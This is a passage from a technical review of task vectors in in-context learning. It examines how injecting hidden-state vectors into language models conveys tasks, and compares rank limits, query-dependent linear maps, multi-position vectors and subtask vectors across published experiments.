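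This theory doesn't apply directly to the usual kind of injection, which changes the last arrow instead of adding a token. A head calculates attention from the hidden states at both the position it reads from and the position it writes to. Changing the last arrow's hidden state therefore changes all its attention scores, and the arrow may attend to different words at the next layer. A prefix can do this only indirectly, by altering the outputs of one layer, which then affect attention in the next.

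The indirect route probably explains why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* and Petrov and colleagues appear to disagree. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* concludes that an inability to change attention isn't the problem, because prefixes change attention patterns in language models and still perform badly. Petrov and colleagues confirmed their result in LLaMA's first layer, where no earlier layer can have an effect, so both findings can be right. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* points to a different problem, that each prefix vector has to both attract attention and determine the direction in which the output moves. When the input is long, the prefix gets only a small share of the attention.

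*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) later proved that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. This doesn't contradict the earlier theory, because the theorem assumes a suitable pretrained model and a prefix as long as necessary, and the paper gives bounds on the length needed for a given precision. The theorem doesn't show that one vector can make an existing language model compute an arbitrary function.

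Other theoretical work also suggests that the model's weights matter more than the size of the prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn through trained prompt vectors. Two examples in the dataset share a token, and the difficulty comes from how the outputs required for that token in the two examples relate to each other. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that conditions on the prompt as evidence. They find that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

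### Replacing the vector with a linear map

If the trouble with a fixed vector is that it treats every query alike, an obvious remedy is to compute a different vector for each query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* does this with a matrix W. It takes the final hidden state h of the bare query and replaces it with h + Wh. The method for finding W is simple:

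1. Take 256 queries for the task. They don't need correct answers.
2. Run the model on each query twice, once alone and once after 30 demonstrations, and store the final hidden state of the last token each time.
3. Put the hidden states of the bare queries in the columns of a matrix H, and put the differences that the demonstrations make in the columns of a matrix Y.
4. Choose the W that minimizes ‖Y − WH‖² + λ‖W‖².

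The first term asks W to predict the effect of the demonstrations from the bare query. The second keeps the entries of W small, so that W doesn't fit the 256 queries too closely. This is ridge regression, and its solution is

W = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation needs no gradient descent, and afterwards each new query needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

The paper compares this map with a fixed vector and with trained networks, using Llama 3.1 8B on eight text classification tasks. The last column measures how far the model's predictions are from those it makes with the full prompt, where zero means identical.

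| Edit to the final hidden state | Average accuracy | Distance from full-prompt predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Not given |
| Fixed vector | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linear map | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| Two-layer network | 77.7% | 0.132 |
| 16-layer network | 79.4% | Not given |
| Full prompt with demonstrations | 82.7% | 0 |

Adding a fixed vector, here the average difference that the demonstrations make, is worse than making no edit. The paper concludes that the edit has to depend on the query. The linear map provides most of the benefit, and the networks improve on it only modestly, although the 16-layer one takes about 5.5 times as long to prepare.

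However, this comparison puts fixed vectors at an unusual disadvantage, because it makes all the edits at the final layer. A fixed vector there can only change each answer's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query. Hendel and colleagues' method also injects the same vector for every query, but at an earlier layer, and it averaged 70.8% on the same model and tasks. The linear map's advantage is therefore about 20 points over a fixed vector at the final layer, but less than 5 over one that later layers can process. Those layers evidently provide much of the dependence on the query that the vector lacks.

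The abstract reports an average improvement of 9.2% over existing task vector methods. This is the gain in one model, LLaMA-2 13B, where the linear map scored 79.5% and the best competitor 70.2%. Across the paper's five models, the gain over the best competitor ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 points and averages 5.7. These competitors were not tuned by gradient descent. When tuned this way, a method that adds fixed vectors at every layer beat the linear map on both LLaMA-2 models, by 6.1 points on the 7B and 1.0 on the 13B.

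The map also did slightly better than other methods on linear regression with six inputs and one output. Always answering zero would give an average squared error of about 6 on this task. Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 5.97 with an extracted task vector, 5.13 with the linear map and 3.97 with the full prompt. So even though the map's edit depends on the query, it recovered less than half of the full prompt's fairly small benefit. These tasks have rank one, so a rank limit doesn't explain the map's shortfall.

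### Why an edit that depends on the query escapes the rank limit

The rank-one limit arises in the toy model because the injected vector is the same for every query, which makes every answer a multiple of the same vector Yβ. An edit of the form Wh can point in a different direction for each query, so the answers don't have to lie on one line. The paper fits W to 256 queries, so W can have a rank of up to 256.

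The same point is easier to see if we treat the edit as a change to the model's weights. Suppose that the next step in the model multiplies a hidden state a by a matrix M, and that the demonstrations or an injection have added v to this hidden state. Then

M(a + v) = (M + (Mv)aᵀ/|a|²)a

because aᵀa = |a|². Adding v to the hidden state therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving the hidden state alone and adding a rank-one matrix to M. This may look like support for the rank limit, since it seems to say that any context amounts to a rank-one change. But the rank-one matrix contains a, which comes from the query, so each query has a different one.

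Suppose the task is to swap e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and M is the identity, which only copies. To turn e₁ into e₂, the context has to add e₂ − e₁, which changes the weights to the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). To turn e₂ into e₁, it has to add e₁ − e₂, which changes the weights to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each matrix differs from the identity by a rank-one matrix. Neither can perform the whole swap, but each gives the right answer for its own query.

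A full prompt can supply a different v for each query because the last arrow attends to both the demonstrations and the query. If the query is "D", the arrow could draw more on demonstrations that start with a capital. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on capitalization, where the query had an unusual influence on which demonstrations received attention. Extraction fixes the mixture that suited the dummy query, so the later layers have to adapt it to a new query.

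The experiments with the linear map don't prove that dependence on the query matters, because the map is also far larger than a fixed vector. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, W has nearly 17 million entries. A fairer comparison would restrict W to rank one, so that W = abᵀ and the edit is a(b·h). This takes only twice as many numbers as a fixed vector, and the query can change only the size and sign of the edit. If the model represents the case of every letter along one direction, that is enough to switch the case of all 52 letters. If such an edit succeeded on case switching where a trained fixed vector at the same layer failed, the fixed vector almost certainly failed because it doesn't depend on the query.

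## Do several vectors or several positions remove the limit?

Injecting several vectors often works better than injecting one, but there is little evidence that higher rank is the reason. On two-way tasks, the gain over a single vector is at most about two points. When several vectors help a lot, either the task has rank one or its answer has several parts, each with its own vector.

Researchers have used several vectors in three ways:

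- At different positions. The vectors sit in separate tokens of one prompt, and the model can draw on all of them for the same answer.
- For different subtasks. The model writes a long answer, and the researcher injects a new vector each time it reaches a new part.
- At different layers. The vectors go into the same token at several depths.

Dong and colleagues' rank argument is about vectors at different positions. If k different vectors are placed in separate tokens, the model's estimate of the task can have a rank of up to k.

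### A vector for every arrow

A prompt with N demonstrations contains N + 1 arrows, one in each demonstration and one after the query. Dong and colleagues fill all of them with task vectors:

1. Write N + 1 separate prompts for the task, each with ten demonstrations and a query.
2. Store the hidden state of the last arrow in each prompt.
3. Run the model on a new prompt with N demonstrations. At the chosen layer, replace the hidden states of its N + 1 arrows with the stored vectors.

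They compared this method with an unaltered prompt and with a prompt in which they replaced only the last arrow. These are the accuracies on two-way tasks, in percent:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | LLaMA 13B: unaltered, one vector, several vectors | Pythia 12B: unaltered, one vector, several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3, 50.7, – | 10.3, 42.3, – |
| 1 | 44.8, 60.4, 61.8 | 41.9, 53.1, 53.9 |
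| 2 | 56.5, 62.4, 64.5 | 50.8, 58.7, 59.2 |
| 3 | 62.2, 66.5, 68.1 | 55.7, 58.8, 59.6 |
| 4 | 67.2, 70.4, 72.5 | 57.9, 59.4, 60.3 |

With four demonstrations in LLaMA 13B, several vectors did better than one by 2.1 points on two-way tasks and by 1.0 point over all tasks, from 84.7% to 85.6%. In Pythia 12B, the gains were 0.9 and 0.3 points. These differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated trials, but several vectors did better in all eight comparisons in the table, so the gain is probably real.

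Adding demonstrations to the prompt helps much more than adding vectors. In LLaMA 13B, a single vector scored 50.7% with a bare query and 70.4% with four demonstrations in the prompt, a gain of almost 20 points. Four extra vectors added only two points, even though each vector came from a prompt with ten demonstrations.

In the linear theory, N demonstrations and one new vector allow a rank of up to N + 1. New vectors in all the arrows raise this to 2N + 1 if they point in different directions. The extra vectors therefore increase the maximum rank from 2 to 3 with one demonstration, and from 5 to 9 with four. The benefit should grow with the number of demonstrations, but in LLaMA 13B it stayed between 1.3 and 2.1 points, with no clear trend.

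If rank were the obstacle, the extra vectors should also help more with two-way tasks than with others. In LLaMA 13B they did, with an average gain of 1.8 points on two-way tasks and 1.0 on knowledge tasks such as naming capitals. But in Pythia 12B, the gain was 0.8 points on two-way tasks and 1.1 on knowledge tasks. On one-way translation and grammar tasks, a single vector did slightly better than several in 11 of the 16 comparisons across the two models.

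Counting rank doesn't explain how ordinary prompts work, either. With ten demonstrations, the linear model's estimate has rank ten at most, which is far too low for 52 independent letters. Yet LLaMA 7B switches case perfectly after ten demonstrations, so it must be using something it learned in training.

Dong and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the dominance of the last arrow, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. They take the consistency of the gains as a sign that the earlier arrows also contribute, though less effectively.

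This explanation is incomplete because the earlier arrows in their experiment don't lack information. Each holds a vector from the end of a ten-demonstration prompt, as the last arrow does. If these vectors have little effect, the model must make little use of the earlier arrows. In Bakalova and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2, cutting the connections that involve those separators did little harm, which supports this conclusion. The linear theory assumes that the model uses every vector equally, so a small gain could mean that this assumption is wrong even if the rank limit is right.

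The multi-vector method also uses more data. With four demonstrations in the prompt, it draws on 50 additional demonstrations, while the single-vector method draws on ten. A useful control would be to put the average of the five vectors at every arrow, which would use all the data but add only one new direction. A more direct test of rank would be to put one, two or more different vectors into a prompt with no demonstrations. Dong and colleagues report neither experiment.

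### Vectors at the output tokens

If the model uses little information from the earlier arrows, the outputs of the demonstrations might be better places to inject a vector. In the linear theory, too, an output token holds the whole demonstration after the first layer joins the input to it. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested these positions on rules that a model can learn only from several demonstrations.

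Their main task gives the model a string of up to ten random characters. The answer is 1 if the string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. A single demonstration gives little information about where the boundary lies. LLaMA 7B needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80% accuracy, whereas one demonstration was enough for 70% on country capitals.

An ordinary task vector worked for capitals but left the model close to chance on string length. Zheng and colleagues then tried the output tokens:

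1. Run the model on a prompt with correct demonstrations, and store the hidden state of every output token at one layer.
2. Run it on a second prompt with different strings and random labels.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the hidden states of the second prompt's output tokens with the stored ones.

Random labels don't reveal the rule, so any improvement has to come from the copied vectors. The table gives accuracy on several such tasks, where guessing would score about 50%.

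| Task | Full prompt | Task vector from one prompt | Task vector averaged over prompts | Vectors at all output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a string of a's and b's | 78% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| Length of a string of any letters | 72% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Is a digit at least 5? | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Is y at least x? (8 demonstrations) | 57% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Is y at least x? (16 demonstrations) | 71% | 55% | 56% | 61% |

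The averaged vector does better than chance on most such tasks and nearly matches the full prompt on digits, so the 2024 paper's conclusion that task vectors "do not exist" for them is too strong. On digits, the averaged vector also scores two points higher than copying the output tokens, contrary to the paper's claim that copying does better on every task, even after averaging. Copying the output tokens usually works better than using one vector, but it recovers only 43% to 71% of the full prompt's advantage over guessing.

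The published version, *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It calls the vectors at the output tokens local task vectors and the usual one at the last separator the global task vector. It reports that local vectors often do better than the global one on this kind of task, and that the pattern also appears in larger models and other model families.

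The global and local vectors are tested in different prompts, which may explain some of the local vectors' advantage. The global vector goes into a bare query, and when it fails, the model's top prediction is often a token other than 0 or 1. The local vectors go into a prompt that still contains labeled strings, which show the answer format even though the labels are random. Injecting the global vector into the last separator of the same randomly labeled prompt would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

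Rank can't explain why the single vector fails here. Whether y is at least x depends on the sign of y − x, and a rank-one matrix with the single row (−1, 1) computes that difference. The other rules also compare just one number with a threshold. The results fit another claim of the linear-combination account, that an injected vector works like one demonstration, which shouldn't be enough for a rule that takes eight demonstrations to learn.

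Demonstrations are more redundant for capitals than for string lengths. "China → Beijing" already points to a mapping the model knows, and "Japan → Tokyo" points to the same one. When Zheng and colleagues erased the hidden states at the output tokens, accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased all of these states. Accuracy on string length fell gradually with each erasure, as expected if every demonstration helped locate the boundary.

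Local vectors also work for capitals, but they work best at layers 6–10, while the global vector works best at layers 12–15. Zheng and colleagues infer that the local vectors merge into a global one when the demonstrations share a mapping the model has already learned, and remain separate when the rule has to come from the prompt.

They also tested whether the local vectors keep details of their own demonstrations. For each output token, they found the directions that encode the length of its string and removed them. This badly reduced accuracy in early layers but made little difference from about layer 13. They conclude that by then the vectors hold a more abstract form of the rule, which would count against the idea that a vector works by pairing a particular input with its output. However, the removal might also do little harm because the last separator has already gathered much of what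 it needs by layer 13.

Copying the output tokens is close to the solution that follows from the rank argument, because n different vectors at n positions allow a rank of up to n. But it requires one vector per demonstration and a prompt with a slot for each, so it barely compresses the demonstrations.

### Why one position can give nothing

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a sharper contrast, with 0% success when intervening at one position and up to 96% at many. Two differences between its experiment and ordinary injection largely explain the 0% result.

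They tried to make Llama 3.2 3B switch from one task to another, using eight tasks that included capitalizing a word, repeating it, doubling a number and judging sentiment. They averaged hidden states from ten prompts for a source task and wrote the averages into a prompt with five demonstrations of a target task. The switch succeeded if the model's answer was correct for the source task.

Replacing the hidden state at only one position never succeeded at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the hidden states of all the demonstrations' output tokens at layer 8 made the model capitalize a word in 94% of cases when the prompt called for repeating it. Also replacing the input tokens' hidden states raised this to 96%, while replacing only the input tokens' hidden states gave 0%. Layer 8 is about 30% of the way up the network. The best layer was at a similar depth in three other models, where success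 on the best task pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

These figures are for favorable pairs of tasks. Over all 56 pairs, the average success rate with the output tokens was 16.7%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and 40 stayed below 10%.

The injection position accounts for most of the difference from earlier work. Hendel and colleagues injected their vector at the last token before the answer, while Cheng and Zhang tried the last token of the final demonstration and the first token of the query. Setting the vector at the demonstration token to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model evidently didn't need it, and a different vector there was unlikely to change the task. Adding noise to the first query token in the lower half of the network reduced accuracy by 53–100%, but that token is part of the word the model has to process, so the model may simply have lost its input.

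The other difference is that the target prompt still contains five demonstrations of a different task. Replacing the output of one leaves the other four intact. When Cheng and Zhang varied the number of positions, replacing one to three gave 0%, ten gave 10% and all of them gave 90%. A single vector might be adequate in a prompt without demonstrations and still have no effect when the prompt demonstrates another task. Conflicting demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hendel and colleagues also left them in the prompt, and the model usually performed the task of the one vector injected at the last arrow.

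So the 0% result doesn't show that one vector is too small to convey a task. It does support two narrower conclusions, both consistent with other work. A classifier identified the task perfectly at a position where injection had no effect, as Li and colleagues also found, and the demonstrations' outputs carry much more information about the task than their inputs do.

Cheng and Zhang go further and argue that the output tokens store a template for the answer's format. For example, capitalizing a word didn't transfer to capitalizing it and adding a period. But their method copies hidden states position by position, so if the outputs have different numbers of tokens, the copied states end up in the wrong positions. They found that a task of repeating a word twice transferred perfectly to a matching format but not to one with three or more repetitions. Misalignment could explain this without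 a template. But when the positions were shuffled, their best pair still succeeded 55% of the time, down from 95%, so exact alignment isn't always necessary.

The scoring may also overstate some successes. Transfer from the capitalizing task to the number-doubling task scored 100%. If the queries were numbers, as in the doubling task, a model could pass by copying its input, because capitalizing "5" leaves it unchanged.

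### One vector for each subtask

Some answers have several parts that each require a different operation. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tasks such as turning "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a French translation. When they injected one vector at the colon before the answer, the models usually produced the first part but not the others.

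Answer length was only part of the problem. On some tasks that repeated one operation on three words or rearranged a whole list, the effect of a single vector lasted through the answer. It faded mainly when the parts of the task were independent. Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to form a vector for a small piece of a task just before they use it.

They tested this by injecting vectors at the commas between the parts. A vector from the colon gave at most 0.4% accuracy on the next part. A vector from the matching comma in a prompt with eight demonstrations raised this to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, but accuracy on the parts after that stayed below 2%. Even the best of these results were worse than what single vectors achieve when each operation is a separate task. Li and colleagues suggest that the full subtask is spread over the colon and the commas.

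Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They used large language models to select suitable instructions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and to write at least 30 examples for each. The resulting 3,096 tasks included rewriting, classification and open-ended writing. They made each vector from six demonstrations and a dummy query, then injected it into a new query. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness, and its grades agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 50.

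In both Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, injection worked best at a middle layer, but it worked well on only a small subset of the tasks. A vector could get the model to translate a sentence into French, label a headline as sports or turn a sentence into a command. It failed to get the model to name each word's part of speech or the category of each item in a list, although the model could do both from demonstrations. Tikhonov and colleagues describe the successful tasks as single-step transformations and the failures as tasks with several steps. Output length alone doesn't explain the difference, since a translated sentence also takes many tokens.

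Format grades were consistently higher than correctness grades. The vector often seemed to convey what kind of answer to give, but not enough to get it right. To explain this, Tikhonov and colleagues considered whether the vector contains the missing information but noise obscures it, or whether the information is elsewhere in the model.

To find out, they built a task with clearly separate parts. The model reads an advertisement for a car and writes its color, city and model in a fixed format:

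{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}

After a prompt with seven examples, the experiment took hidden states at layer 15 from tokens inside an example's output. For instance, the hidden state of the punctuation just before "Berlin" was injected at the same place in a new output, before the city. The experiment compared this with no injection and with a single ordinary task vector at the arrow. The table shows the average probability that Llama-3 8B gave to the correct next token over 100 test cases.

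| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The ordinary task vector made almost no difference. The results for color, city and model values are the best evidence that the matching tokens hold subtask vectors, because the right values differ between cars. A hidden state from just before "Berlin" made "Vancouver" more likely, so it must encode something like "give the city". The results for attribute names are weaker evidence, because the word "color" comes next in every example and a hidden state that encodes only the next word would give the same result.

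Using separate vectors for separate parts of an answer doesn't increase the rank available for any one part. When the model writes the city, only one injected vector is meant to guide its output, and the rank argument applies to that vector as it would in a shorter task. These experiments show that a vector's influence can be confined to part of an answer, which is a different limitation from the one on rank.

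A two-way task can't be divided in the same way, because its answer is a single word and the model has to choose between two operations before writing it. Subtask vectors would help only if something chose the right one for each query. That would probably work quite well for case switching. Going by LLaMA 7B's scores with one-way vectors, using a simple program to pick the vector for each query should give the right answer about 95% of the time, compared with 55% for one two-way vector. This would get around the limit by making the edit depend on the query, without raising the rank of any one edit.

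### Several layers

Li and colleagues suggest that some tasks may need vectors at several layers, though they didn't test multi-layer methods. Counting the fruits in a list, for instance, might require intermediate results that no single layer contains. Such tasks were still difficult with function vectors, so the problem probably isn't just that replacement erases what earlier layers computed.

*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) combines information from several layers and several separators. It treats the vector as if it were a set of weights that improves with each demonstration. If V₂ is the vector at the separator associated with the second demonstration and V₃ the one associated with the third, the difference

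E₃ = V₃ − V₂

measures the influence of the third demonstration and plays the role of a gradient. The method combines these differences with momentum, a standard optimization technique in which earlier steps continue to influence later ones, and adds the result to the last vector.

This method draws on several positions but produces a single improved vector for each layer. Under the linear theory, the differences are weighted sums of demonstrations, so combining them gives another weighted sum. The weights may be better, but the rank available from one layer is still one.

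Another early method, implicit in-context learning, adds a mixture of a context vector and the query's own activations back into the model. Its reported accuracy on nine tasks and three model architectures was comparable to that of ordinary prompting with demonstrations, while it used only as much compute as running the query alone. Because the mixture includes the query's activations, the edit varies by query, so the method's success can't show whether fixed vectors at more layers would be enough.

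Dong and colleagues don't discuss injection at several layers, but their toy model suggests it could raise the rank. Suppose the token with the task vector holds (Xβ₁ | Yβ₁) when one layer reads it, and someone overwrites it with (Xβ₂ | Yβ₂) before the next layer. The first layer adds a multiple of Yβ₁ to the answer, and the second adds a multiple of Yβ₂. The answers then don't have to lie on one line, so the mapping can have rank two. Using the same vector at both layers would only add another multiple of Yβ₁.

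This depends on the toy model keeping the task vector and the answer in separate tokens. In a language model, both are in the last arrow token, so a second replacement there erases whatever the first contributed to the answer. Adding the vectors would avoid this. The tuned method that beat the query-dependent linear map on two LLaMA-2 models does add its vectors, but the comparison used text classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to choose between a mapping and its inverse.
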